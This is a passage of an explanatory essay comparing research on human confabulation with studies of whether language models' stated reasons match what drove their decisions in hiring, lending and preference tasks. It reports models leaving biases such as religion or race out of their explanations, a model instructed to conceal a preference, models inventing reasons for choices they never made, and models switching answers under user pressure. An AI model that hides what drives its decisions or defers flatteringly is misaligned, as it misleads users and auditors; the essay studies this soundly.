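The exact cut-off has limited effect because few factors lie near it. Among factors that flipped at least some decisions, only 8.2 per cent had mention rates between 20 and 40 per cent, while 55.5 per cent had rates above 50 per cent and 25.3 per cent had rates of 10 per cent or less.

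Another weak point is the language model that judged whether the reasons cited a factor. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and the judge matched their consensus on 84. It tended to err by counting a passing mention as a reason, which would make the method miss some unstated biases rather than report false ones. It can also miss an indirect mention, such as praise for an activity that is common in one group. Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method by instructing a Gemma model to favour certain applicants and either conceal the preference or state it. The method caught 34 of 40 concealed preferences and correctly discarded all 40 stated ones.

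The versions can differ in more than the intended factor. The quality check rejected 42 per cent of the proposed factors for this reason. A test of school prestige, for instance, had replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college. Some doubtful pairs still passed. In an example meant to vary only the tone of a loan application, the casual version asks for money to "just relax", while the formal one mentions a holiday for the applicant's family. A lender might reasonably prefer the second regardless of tone. The gender and race edits in hiring were cleaner, since most changed only names, pronouns or affiliations.

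Newer models may show less bias for audits to detect. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of demographic cues on the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to job applicants. Changing the cue altered the shortlist about as much as repeating the same request did, and less in the case of GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor who ran each request only once could easily mistake this run-to-run variation for bias.

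### One debt ratio with two weights

In the model's explanations, a debt ratio rules out one applicant and hardly matters for another, which looks like criteria shifting in people. The direction of the bias also has a human precedent, since volunteers in the 2006 admissions experiment favoured Black candidates and gave other reasons. Each of the model's explanations is accurate about the file, as was the manager's remark about the master's degree.

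The evidence for shifting criteria is weaker for the model, however. In the police-chief experiment, the researchers measured how much importance volunteers gave to education. Arcuschin and colleagues measured what the model decided and what it mentioned, but not how heavily the debt ratio counted across all the applications. They also selected their examples from pairs in which the decision had flipped.

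Any flip in the decision would produce a contrast of this kind, because a response that ends in rejection will normally describe the applicant's weaknesses as serious, while one that ends in approval will describe them as tolerable. If a model judged the same application twice and happened to give different answers, it would probably give the debt ratio different weights too, with no bias involved. To show that religion shifts the criteria, researchers would have to ask the model how much the ratio matters in every pair, including those where the decision stayed the same, and compare the difference within pairs with the difference between repeated runs.

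The human experiments suggest another test. Volunteers who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the candidate's gender showed no bias, although the 2020 replication did not repeat that part. Researchers could similarly have a model write down its criteria and their weights from the job description alone, then show it the application and compare the gap in its choices with the gap for a model that had not committed to criteria first. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

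In the closest work, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a language model is given a fixed list of criteria for scoring applicants. When the researchers changed the cues to an applicant's identity, most average scores barely changed, though a few shifted detectably. This is encouraging, but the study compared versions of an applicant, not scoring with and without fixed criteria, so it doesn't show that the list prevented bias.

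A fixed list of criteria may also be insufficient. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of models that grade other models' work, reports that fixing the criteria in advance makes verdicts more consistent. But it also describes judges that favoured output from their own model family even under fully objective criteria, and in some cases accepted as many as half of the wrong answers. Even with a fixed list, the judge still decides whether a given answer or applicant meets each criterion, and a preference can influence that decision.

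### When the reasons reach another reader

Some hiring software has a model summarise each application, and a recruiter or another model then uses the summary as evidence when choosing applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether the applicant's name affects such summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from standard American job descriptions, matched them to real vacancies and made eight versions of each résumé, with names that signalled different combinations of race and gender. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three sentences restricted to facts in the résumé and a fourth explaining how well the applicant suited the job.

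The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the applicant's name. The evaluative sentence varied more, mainly because of large differences in a minority of cases. For example, Llama summarised the same applicant for a chief executive's job under two names. The summary with an Asian woman's name mentioned "the ability to direct staff", while the one with a Black man's name listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". A program that rates how strongly a text presents someone as acting on their own initiative gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. Many human readers would see a smaller difference.

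Nghiem and colleagues had the models write every summary twice under the same name to separate the effect of the name from ordinary variation. Large differences were more common between names than between repeated runs for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but barely more common for GPT-4o-mini. No group was consistently favored, so the test Arcuschin and colleagues use would detect no bias.

The summaries almost never contained the applicant's first name, so a recruiter reading one would have little reason to suspect that the name had shaped it. To see whether the wording could change a decision, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the applicants from 1 to 10 using the résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. The table shows how often the same applicant passed under one name and failed under another, with a pass mark of 6 and summaries written by Gemma.

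| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The evaluative sentence was clearly the least stable basis for a decision. Scores based on the full summary were at least as stable as those based on the résumé with one judge and slightly less stable with the other, which suggests that the factual sentences prevent most of the variation. But among the tenth of applicants whose evaluative sentences varied most in how much initiative they conveyed, scores for the full summary differed by at least two points in 15.2 per cent of cases, compared with 7.2 per cent for the résumé.

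When the judges read the résumé directly, their scores differed consistently by race. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, this pattern disappeared when it saw only the evaluative sentence. All the judges were language models, so the experiment does not show how a human recruiter would respond.

Much of the instability had little to do with names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name altered the wording unusually much, the wording also varied unusually when the model wrote the summary again under the same name. An employer could therefore find most of these cases by having the model summarise each application twice, and send those with conflicting summaries to a person, without knowing or guessing anyone's race or gender.

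## Explaining a choice that was never made

When a volunteer in a hiring experiment says that they based their choice on education, researchers usually can't prove that this particular volunteer is wrong. Other psychologists have come closer to such proof by controlling what causes a choice or by asking people to explain a choice they did not make. Researchers have since tried similar methods on language models.

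### Stockings, detergent and spilled coffee

Nisbett and Wilson report in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that the experiment with identical stockings began as a failed attempt to influence shoppers by changing how garments smelled. They found an effect of position instead. The 52 passers-by, who thought they were answering a consumer survey, chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at them.

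In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, in this case "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They gave reasons that may well have been true, such as that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

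People also reported influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the passage more moving.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by looking back at how they made it. They base these judgments on theories about behaviour that they share with the people around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party "because I liked the people" may only have thought about why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that none of their worst enemies had been there. On this account, an explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be one that most people would guess.

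Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and reported how each of the five factors had affected their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would affect someone's ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

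| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers reported accurately only on intelligence, where everybody knows that academic success counts. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. The low correlations are imprecise because there were only five factors to compare, but the readers' reports stayed close to the observers' guesses throughout.

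Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge. An accurate report shows that people observed their own thinking only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This tests for privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own decision process that an observer of the same behaviour would lack. Some later studies found more accurate self-reports than these experiments suggest.

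### Whether position was a reason

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the data are undermined by demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects, and that the comparison with observers is confounded.

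A different objection is that position was not the kind of thing a shopper could give as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people followed their usual shopping habits, looking from left to right and holding off on a choice until they had seen the later items. Position would then have affected the order in which they handled the stockings, which would have affected how each pair seemed. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest could be describing her decision correctly, even though the pairs were identical. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

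The invented manager could use the same defence. Suppose a woman's name makes her twelve years in the trade look like routine work to him, and he says her experience seemed thin. He is reporting an impression he really had, so it is doubtful that he is confabulating, but he still leaves out the influence of her gender. The objection weakens the case against introspection, but it doesn't justify relying on stated reasons to detect bias.

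### Split-brain patients

In split-brain patients, the part of the brain that explains an action may have no information about its cause. Surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half produces speech.

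In 1978, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient whose left hemisphere saw a picture of a chicken's claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. Asked to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had information about the choice of shovel but not about the snow, so it produced a reason that fitted the information it had. Gazzaniga later called the system that produces such explanations "the interpreter".

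*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* notes that researchers extrapolated from split-brain patients to healthy people. That is the weakest step in the argument, because the surgery had cut the connection through which a healthy brain might pass on the reason. The case shows that someone who lacks the relevant information can produce a fluent explanation instead of saying "I don't know", but not how often healthy people lack that information.

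### Swapped photographs

A choice-swap experiment asks healthy people to explain why they chose an option they had rejected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter hid a copy of the rejected photograph behind the chosen one and used sleight of hand to give the participant the wrong face. He then asked why the participant had chosen it.

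Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes participants who mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Johansson and colleagues called this failure choice blindness. It was as common with dissimilar faces as with similar ones, but less common when participants had unlimited time to choose. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones.

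*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method's main advantage is that it can show that a particular person's explanation is false. The stockings experiment showed that position affected shoppers' choices overall, but any one shopper might have chosen the right-hand pair for some other reason. With this method, if someone who picked a blonde woman says "I chose her because she had dark hair", that can't have been the reason.

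Some explanations referred to features that only the substituted face had. Others described the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations fitted either face. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the explanations of real and false choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Participants questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but did so in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

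The experiment does not establish the radical reading of this similarity that Johansson and colleagues considered, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful explanation is what needs proving. A witness can describe a false memory as confidently as a true one, but that doesn't mean all memories are false. Participants may also have taken the question as a request to say what was attractive about the face in front of them, in which case their answers could be honest without explaining the earlier choice.

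### Reversed moral opinions

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park about moral questions, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. People tend to have a stronger stake in such questions than in which of two strangers is prettier. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a paper slip attached to the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, revealing opposite versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to.

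The experimenters then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. The trick had reversed two of these answers. Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, either immediately or by saying afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Those who had expressed stronger agreement or disagreement were more likely to notice. Even when the original answer was at the end of the scale, though, almost a third of reversals went uncorrected.

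Participants could accept a reversed answer without defending it, so Hall and colleagues gave transcripts to three raters who did not know the original answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The arguments were also stronger when the reversed rating was more extreme.

An argument for government surveillance can't explain why someone had just opposed it. But the participants may have believed all along that the argument had some force, since thoughtful people can see both sides of such a question. Hall and colleagues suggest that the results may show flexibility and openness to change. If so, the arguments could be sincere even though they are poor evidence about the original choice.

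### Noticing a swap without objecting

People who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. They may think they pressed the wrong key, hesitate to accuse the experimenter, or assume the swap is part of the task. Someone who knows the photograph is wrong but invents reasons for choosing it is playing along rather than confabulating.

Hall and colleagues anticipated this objection. They had told participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions, and participants could easily have said "I must have misread". Participants also seemed surprised when they learned of the trick. The researchers thought that, if anything, people embarrassed at having defended the wrong answer might falsely claim to have noticed.

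In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the objection with photographs on a computer. In their first experiment, 41 participants each encountered eight swaps in 30 trials and saw the wrong picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When later shown all the pairs on a sheet, they identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Altogether, they reported 92 per cent of the swaps.

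Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but all ten said afterwards that they had noticed the swapped pictures. Nine had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they did not mention. In a second experiment with faces, people again noticed swaps that they did not report.

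This is good evidence that silence doesn't reliably indicate that someone missed a swap, but it doesn't show that people noticed most of the swaps in 2005. The computer experiment used no sleight of hand, gave people more time to look and included more swaps, and people objected more often as it went on. The sheet may also have helped people work out afterwards which pictures had been swapped. A wider pupil shows that the brain responded to the mismatch, but the person may not have been aware of it.

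Objecting is also an imperfect sign of self-knowledge. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people judge what they chose partly by what they remember doing.

### Swapped answers from an AI assistant

Companies often train AI assistants on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used this task in a choice-swap experiment. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice.

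Participants did not object to 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. This is close to the 87 per cent for photographs, but it is less striking given what the participants wrote.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong response | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped response | 21% |
| Praise too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

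Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the swapped text. In one, a participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But 69 explanations fitted the original choice. These participants may have written from memory without rereading the page, in which case they were explaining a choice they had actually made.

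Nine participants objected to none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, so some of those who stayed silent had noticed it. The experiment therefore shows that people rarely correct a false record of their choice, at least in this kind of paid online work. It shows much less about how many of them confabulate.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

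Wu also gave 200 pairs of responses to 15 models. Each model chose the better response and explained why. Wu then calmly congratulated it on preferring the other one and asked it to say more. The models did not typically accept this false statement. Nine did so in no more than 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 per cent. In one case that looks like confabulation, DeepSeek-V3 first called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after the false message.

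In another version, each model gave only a letter, with no reasoning. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught the false statement almost every time, and one accepted it less often when the reasoning was missing. Wu's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%" without mentioning that this was far from typical.

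Acceptance may also reflect deference to the user. In a further test, the user correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Half of the 13 models with valid results switched at least 91 per cent of the time. Those models had no false statement to detect, so their switching is better evidence of how they respond to pressure than of what they know about their choices.

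The test differs from the human experiments because the model could reread its earlier choice in the conversation when it was told it had chosen something else. A participant handed the wrong photograph can check it only against memory.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, usually after giving it advice supposedly from another model. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when they had replaced that answer with "xx". With its first answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. The researchers did not ask the model to explain its choices, but the results suggest that a model's consistency depends heavily on rereading what it wrote.

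### A secret choice that did not exist

In a choice-swap experiment, participants make a real choice, even if they then explain a different one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes experiments in which a model explains a choice it had not yet made. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". They later had to reveal the choice.

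The experimenter's program wrote "DONE" itself, so the text was the same in every run. The model's internal state at that point was also the same, because it depends only on the text so far. Yet the answers to the later question were spread across all ten options, and the same state could not have stored option 3 as the choice in one run and option 7 in another. The number was determined only when the program picked an answer at random from the model's probabilities.

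For comparison, when the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. When the program had already picked a number and added it to the conversation, the models' later answers favoured that number in about 99 per cent of cases. The models could keep to a secret choice if the text contained one, but the original game had no record of one.

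The model was then asked why it had chosen its option. Its explanation supported whichever number the program had picked. If the prompt had included both a choice and a reason for it, such as that the option was even-numbered, the model repeated that reason. An explanation can therefore be accurate or invented to fit the choice, and its wording may not show which.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence from people in one respect, because there was no earlier choice for the explanation to describe. But something in the prompt or their training must have made the models favour some options over others. The experiment therefore rules out a true explanation of why the model had secretly chosen option 7 beforehand, but not of why option 7 was likely.

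Screening a job applicant also differs from this game because the model has a résumé to respond to, and any reasoning it writes before "yes" or "no" can affect the answer. The result applies most directly to explanations requested after a close decision. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent and the program happens to pick "no". The model may then explain the rejection as if the applicant's weaknesses had clearly settled it, although "yes" was the more likely answer.

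### How a model says it adds

In the secret-choice game, the model had no earlier choice to remember. Claude 3.5 Haiku did perform a computation when it added 36 and 59 in Anthropic's 2025 research, but it described the method taught in school instead of the one it had used.

Researchers can check claims about such computations by changing the computations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes another test on the same model, in which researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the model's own account, but the features come from a substitute model that researchers trained to imitate the original,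 and the substitute may work differently inside.

The addition example fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory closely. Almost anyone asked how a sum is done would guess that you carry the 1, so the model's answer shows no sign of privileged access. The example also shows that a model can give a false explanation without having anything embarrassing to hide. A model that leaves race out of its reasons for a loan decision may be avoiding a forbidden subject, or it may have no access to the cause. One arithmetic example from a small model can't establish how often either happens.

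Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal states into English. They use one copy of the model to describe a state and another to rebuild the state from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does, and they compare this with the gap between people's introspective reports and the processes behind their behaviour. If a description of a model's state mentioned an applicant's race, for example, that would not show that race affected the decision. Researchers would still have to change the state and see whether the decision changed.

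## How accurately people and models report what drove a choice

People gave wrong reasons for choosing stockings and photographs, and models gave wrong reasons for choosing secret numbers. But the researchers designed those situations to make errors easy to detect, so the results are weak evidence of how often people are right about why they made ordinary decisions, such as which home to rent or which finalist to hire. To find out, researchers would need to measure what drove a series of choices and compare it with the chooser's own report.

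### Early replies to Nisbett and Wilson

In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by plausible guesswork. Smith and Miller objected a year later that no result could refute this claim as stated, because a wrong report counts as evidence of guesswork and a right one can always be explained as a lucky guess.

They also objected that the claim defined causes in a way that participants could not observe. In the job-application experiment, for example, each reader saw a file either with or without the spilled coffee, and the "effect" of the spill was the difference between the two groups' average ratings. No reader could observe that difference, however well she knew her own mind. When Smith and Miller reanalysed this experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. They recommended that researchers study when people have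 such access rather than whether they do.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) propose that people can report what they were paying attention to if someone asks while it is still in short-term memory. Otherwise, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed encouraged participants to infer their answers. Some researchers questioned participants long after the event. Others gave them enough background to answer without remembering anything, for example by telling them that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asking why.

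People report what drove a choice much more accurately when they state their reasons as they go. When Dulany and O'Connell had participants sort cards into two piles in 1963, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. They were repeating an experiment from the early 1960s that had seemed to show that something other than the stated rules guided the sorting, because participants put about 72 per cent of cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule on only 48 per cent of trials. Guessing can explain this gap, since someone who doesn't know the rule will still pick the right pile half the time. A person who knows the answer on 44 per cent of trials, close to the 48 per cent observed, and guesses on the other 56 per cent will get 44 + 28 = 72 per cent right.

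This shows that people follow the rules they state, in a task where they had no reason to prefer one pile. The invented manager's reasons also fit every hire, because he chooses the reason to suit the man. Ericsson and Simon also accept that reports leave things out, quoting the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Unstated factors are omissions, so their defence of verbal reports helps little with them.

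### Weights recovered from a hundred choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately people report what drove their choices, in five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would later have to report it.

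A person's choices reveal how much each attribute matters to them. Suppose two homes differ only in size and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for quiet, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A person who gives size a weight of 0.6 and quiet a weight of 0.2 values A at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56 and B at 0.48, and chooses A. A person who gives both a weight of 0.4 values A at 0.40 and B at 0.56, and chooses B. One choice is compatible with many sets of weights, but 100 choices narrow them down considerably. Morris and colleagues also allowed for common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighs and adds up all the attributes, but only 40 per cent of these participants did so, and the older method had probably misjudged how much people know about what drives their choices.

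Afterwards the participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine recovered ones. The table gives the average correlations.

| Choices | All participants | Without those who used one attribute | Paid observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
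| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

These figures are much higher than specialists expected. Of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the homes task, only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. The average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty predicted 0.32.

People knew less about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and self-insight questionnaires did not predict who would be accurate. An employer therefore can't identify which managers report reliably by asking them how well they know themselves.

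Comparing participants with the observers in the last column tests whether participants have privileged access to their own weights. Morris and colleagues showed each observer one participant's 100 choices and paid for accurate answers about that person's weights. A participant who only inferred her weights from her choices, or relied on common knowledge about renting, would have had no advantage over an observer. But the observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

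That is a harder test than the job-application experiment, where the observers had seen neither the file nor the ratings. It still doesn't prove that people observe their own thinking, because a participant might know from past moves that she hates small rooms, which a stranger wouldn't know. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and other respects did no better than other observers. Observers also recovered much of the weighting from the choices alone, which suggests that some of the participants' accuracy didn't require special access to their own thinking.

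### Random preferences trained into a model

With a language model, researchers can go further and set its preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers named after familiar figures, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. The researchers drew each character five weights at random between −100 and 100 for features such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices, without ever including the weights in the training text.

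The models learned the preferences well. In new choices, the weights they used correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which lacked this training, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the trained models' accuracy.

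Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. This last result is harder to interpret, because a model may use the same general knowledge to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to report the weights.

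Plunkett and colleagues write that the trained models come close to the best human result, which they give as about 0.80, but the two experiments differ too much for that comparison.

| | People choosing homes or films | Models choosing for characters |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Their own | Random numbers |
| Attributes in each choice | Nine | Five |
| What the correlation covers | One person's nine weights, then an average over people | About 500 weights from 100 characters |
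| Earlier choices available | In memory | None in the conversation |
| Comparison group | Strangers who saw the choices | The original model, which had not learned from them |

Some of these differences favour the people. Around half of the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Ordinary preferences are also easier to guess than random ones. Another difference favours the models, which had practice in reporting before they reached 0.75, unlike the people.

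The difference in comparison groups matters most for privileged access. The original model did badly because it had no information about Macbeth's new tastes. An observer given the 50 training choices might have inferred the weights as accurately as the trained model reported them, or more accurately. The experiment shows that a model can put into words a preference it learned only from examples, but not that it knows something an observer of the same behaviour would miss. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the model introspects. They note that training on the choices may have created a habit of giving the matching reports, without the model examining anything.

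### Explanations as predictions

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They trained Llama 70B to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would choose the more profitable of two business options. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, but this advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story it would write.

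Predicting a choice is easier than explaining it. To predict its choice, a model may work out its answer internally and report a feature of it, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can be certain she would name Tide as a detergent without knowing that the words "ocean" and "moon" made her think of it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the observer comparison to explanations. Its 18 models each answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained the answer. Other models then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

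(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, which is a score of 30 per cent. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent.

To check whether explanations help merely because they are sensible, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

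| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, by more than chance would explain. Part of the advantage could come from models drawing on reasoning they had written but not shown, though the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage.

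The advantage is small, though. Predictors were wrong roughly 30 per cent of the time without explanations, so a difference of 3 points in the score means about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Explanations by other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson's theory could account for that part but not the rest.

### Training a model to explain itself

A model trained to give better explanations may learn to recite explanations that are no longer true of it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested for this with Qwen3-8B. They gave it multiple-choice questions containing a hint, then asked how its answer would change without the hint. They found the correct reply by removing the hint and running the model again, and trained it on these replies. The training also penalised any change in how it answered ordinary questions.

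The model's behaviour drifted slightly despite a penalty on drifting, so some of the explanations it had learned became false. In new cases where its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for verdicts on users' moral disputes and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. A model that recited its training examples would have described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

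Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from one run of the model into another. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across the places they tried, compared with about 0.53 in the version trained without the penalty. This suggests the model had come to use much the same computation to answer a question and to explain the answer.

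The method requires someone to name the suspected cue. Someone could ask a model trained this way whether an applicant's name had mattered, but the model would not necessarily report the name's influence unprompted. Guo and colleagues studied hints, framing and the user's stated role, not an applicant's race.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, reports a less encouraging result. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and they rated their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. They could also use a tool described as clearing internal buffers and restoring a neutral state. The tool did nothing for the task, but ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after a model used it. A plainly described status check had much less effect. The tool's description was enough to produce the drop, and telling the models to disregard such language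 did not prevent it in two of the four.

This resembles the case of the students who thought the messy crib had made a passage from Updike more moving. In both cases, the reports matched expectations about what would have an effect. Szeider also leaves open the possibility that the wording changed some internal state and the models reported it correctly. The experiment concerns ratings of strain, not reasons for a choice, so it doesn't contradict the work on trained preferences. It does give auditors a reason to vary the wording of their questions before they trust the answers.

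### Factors a speaker may want to disown

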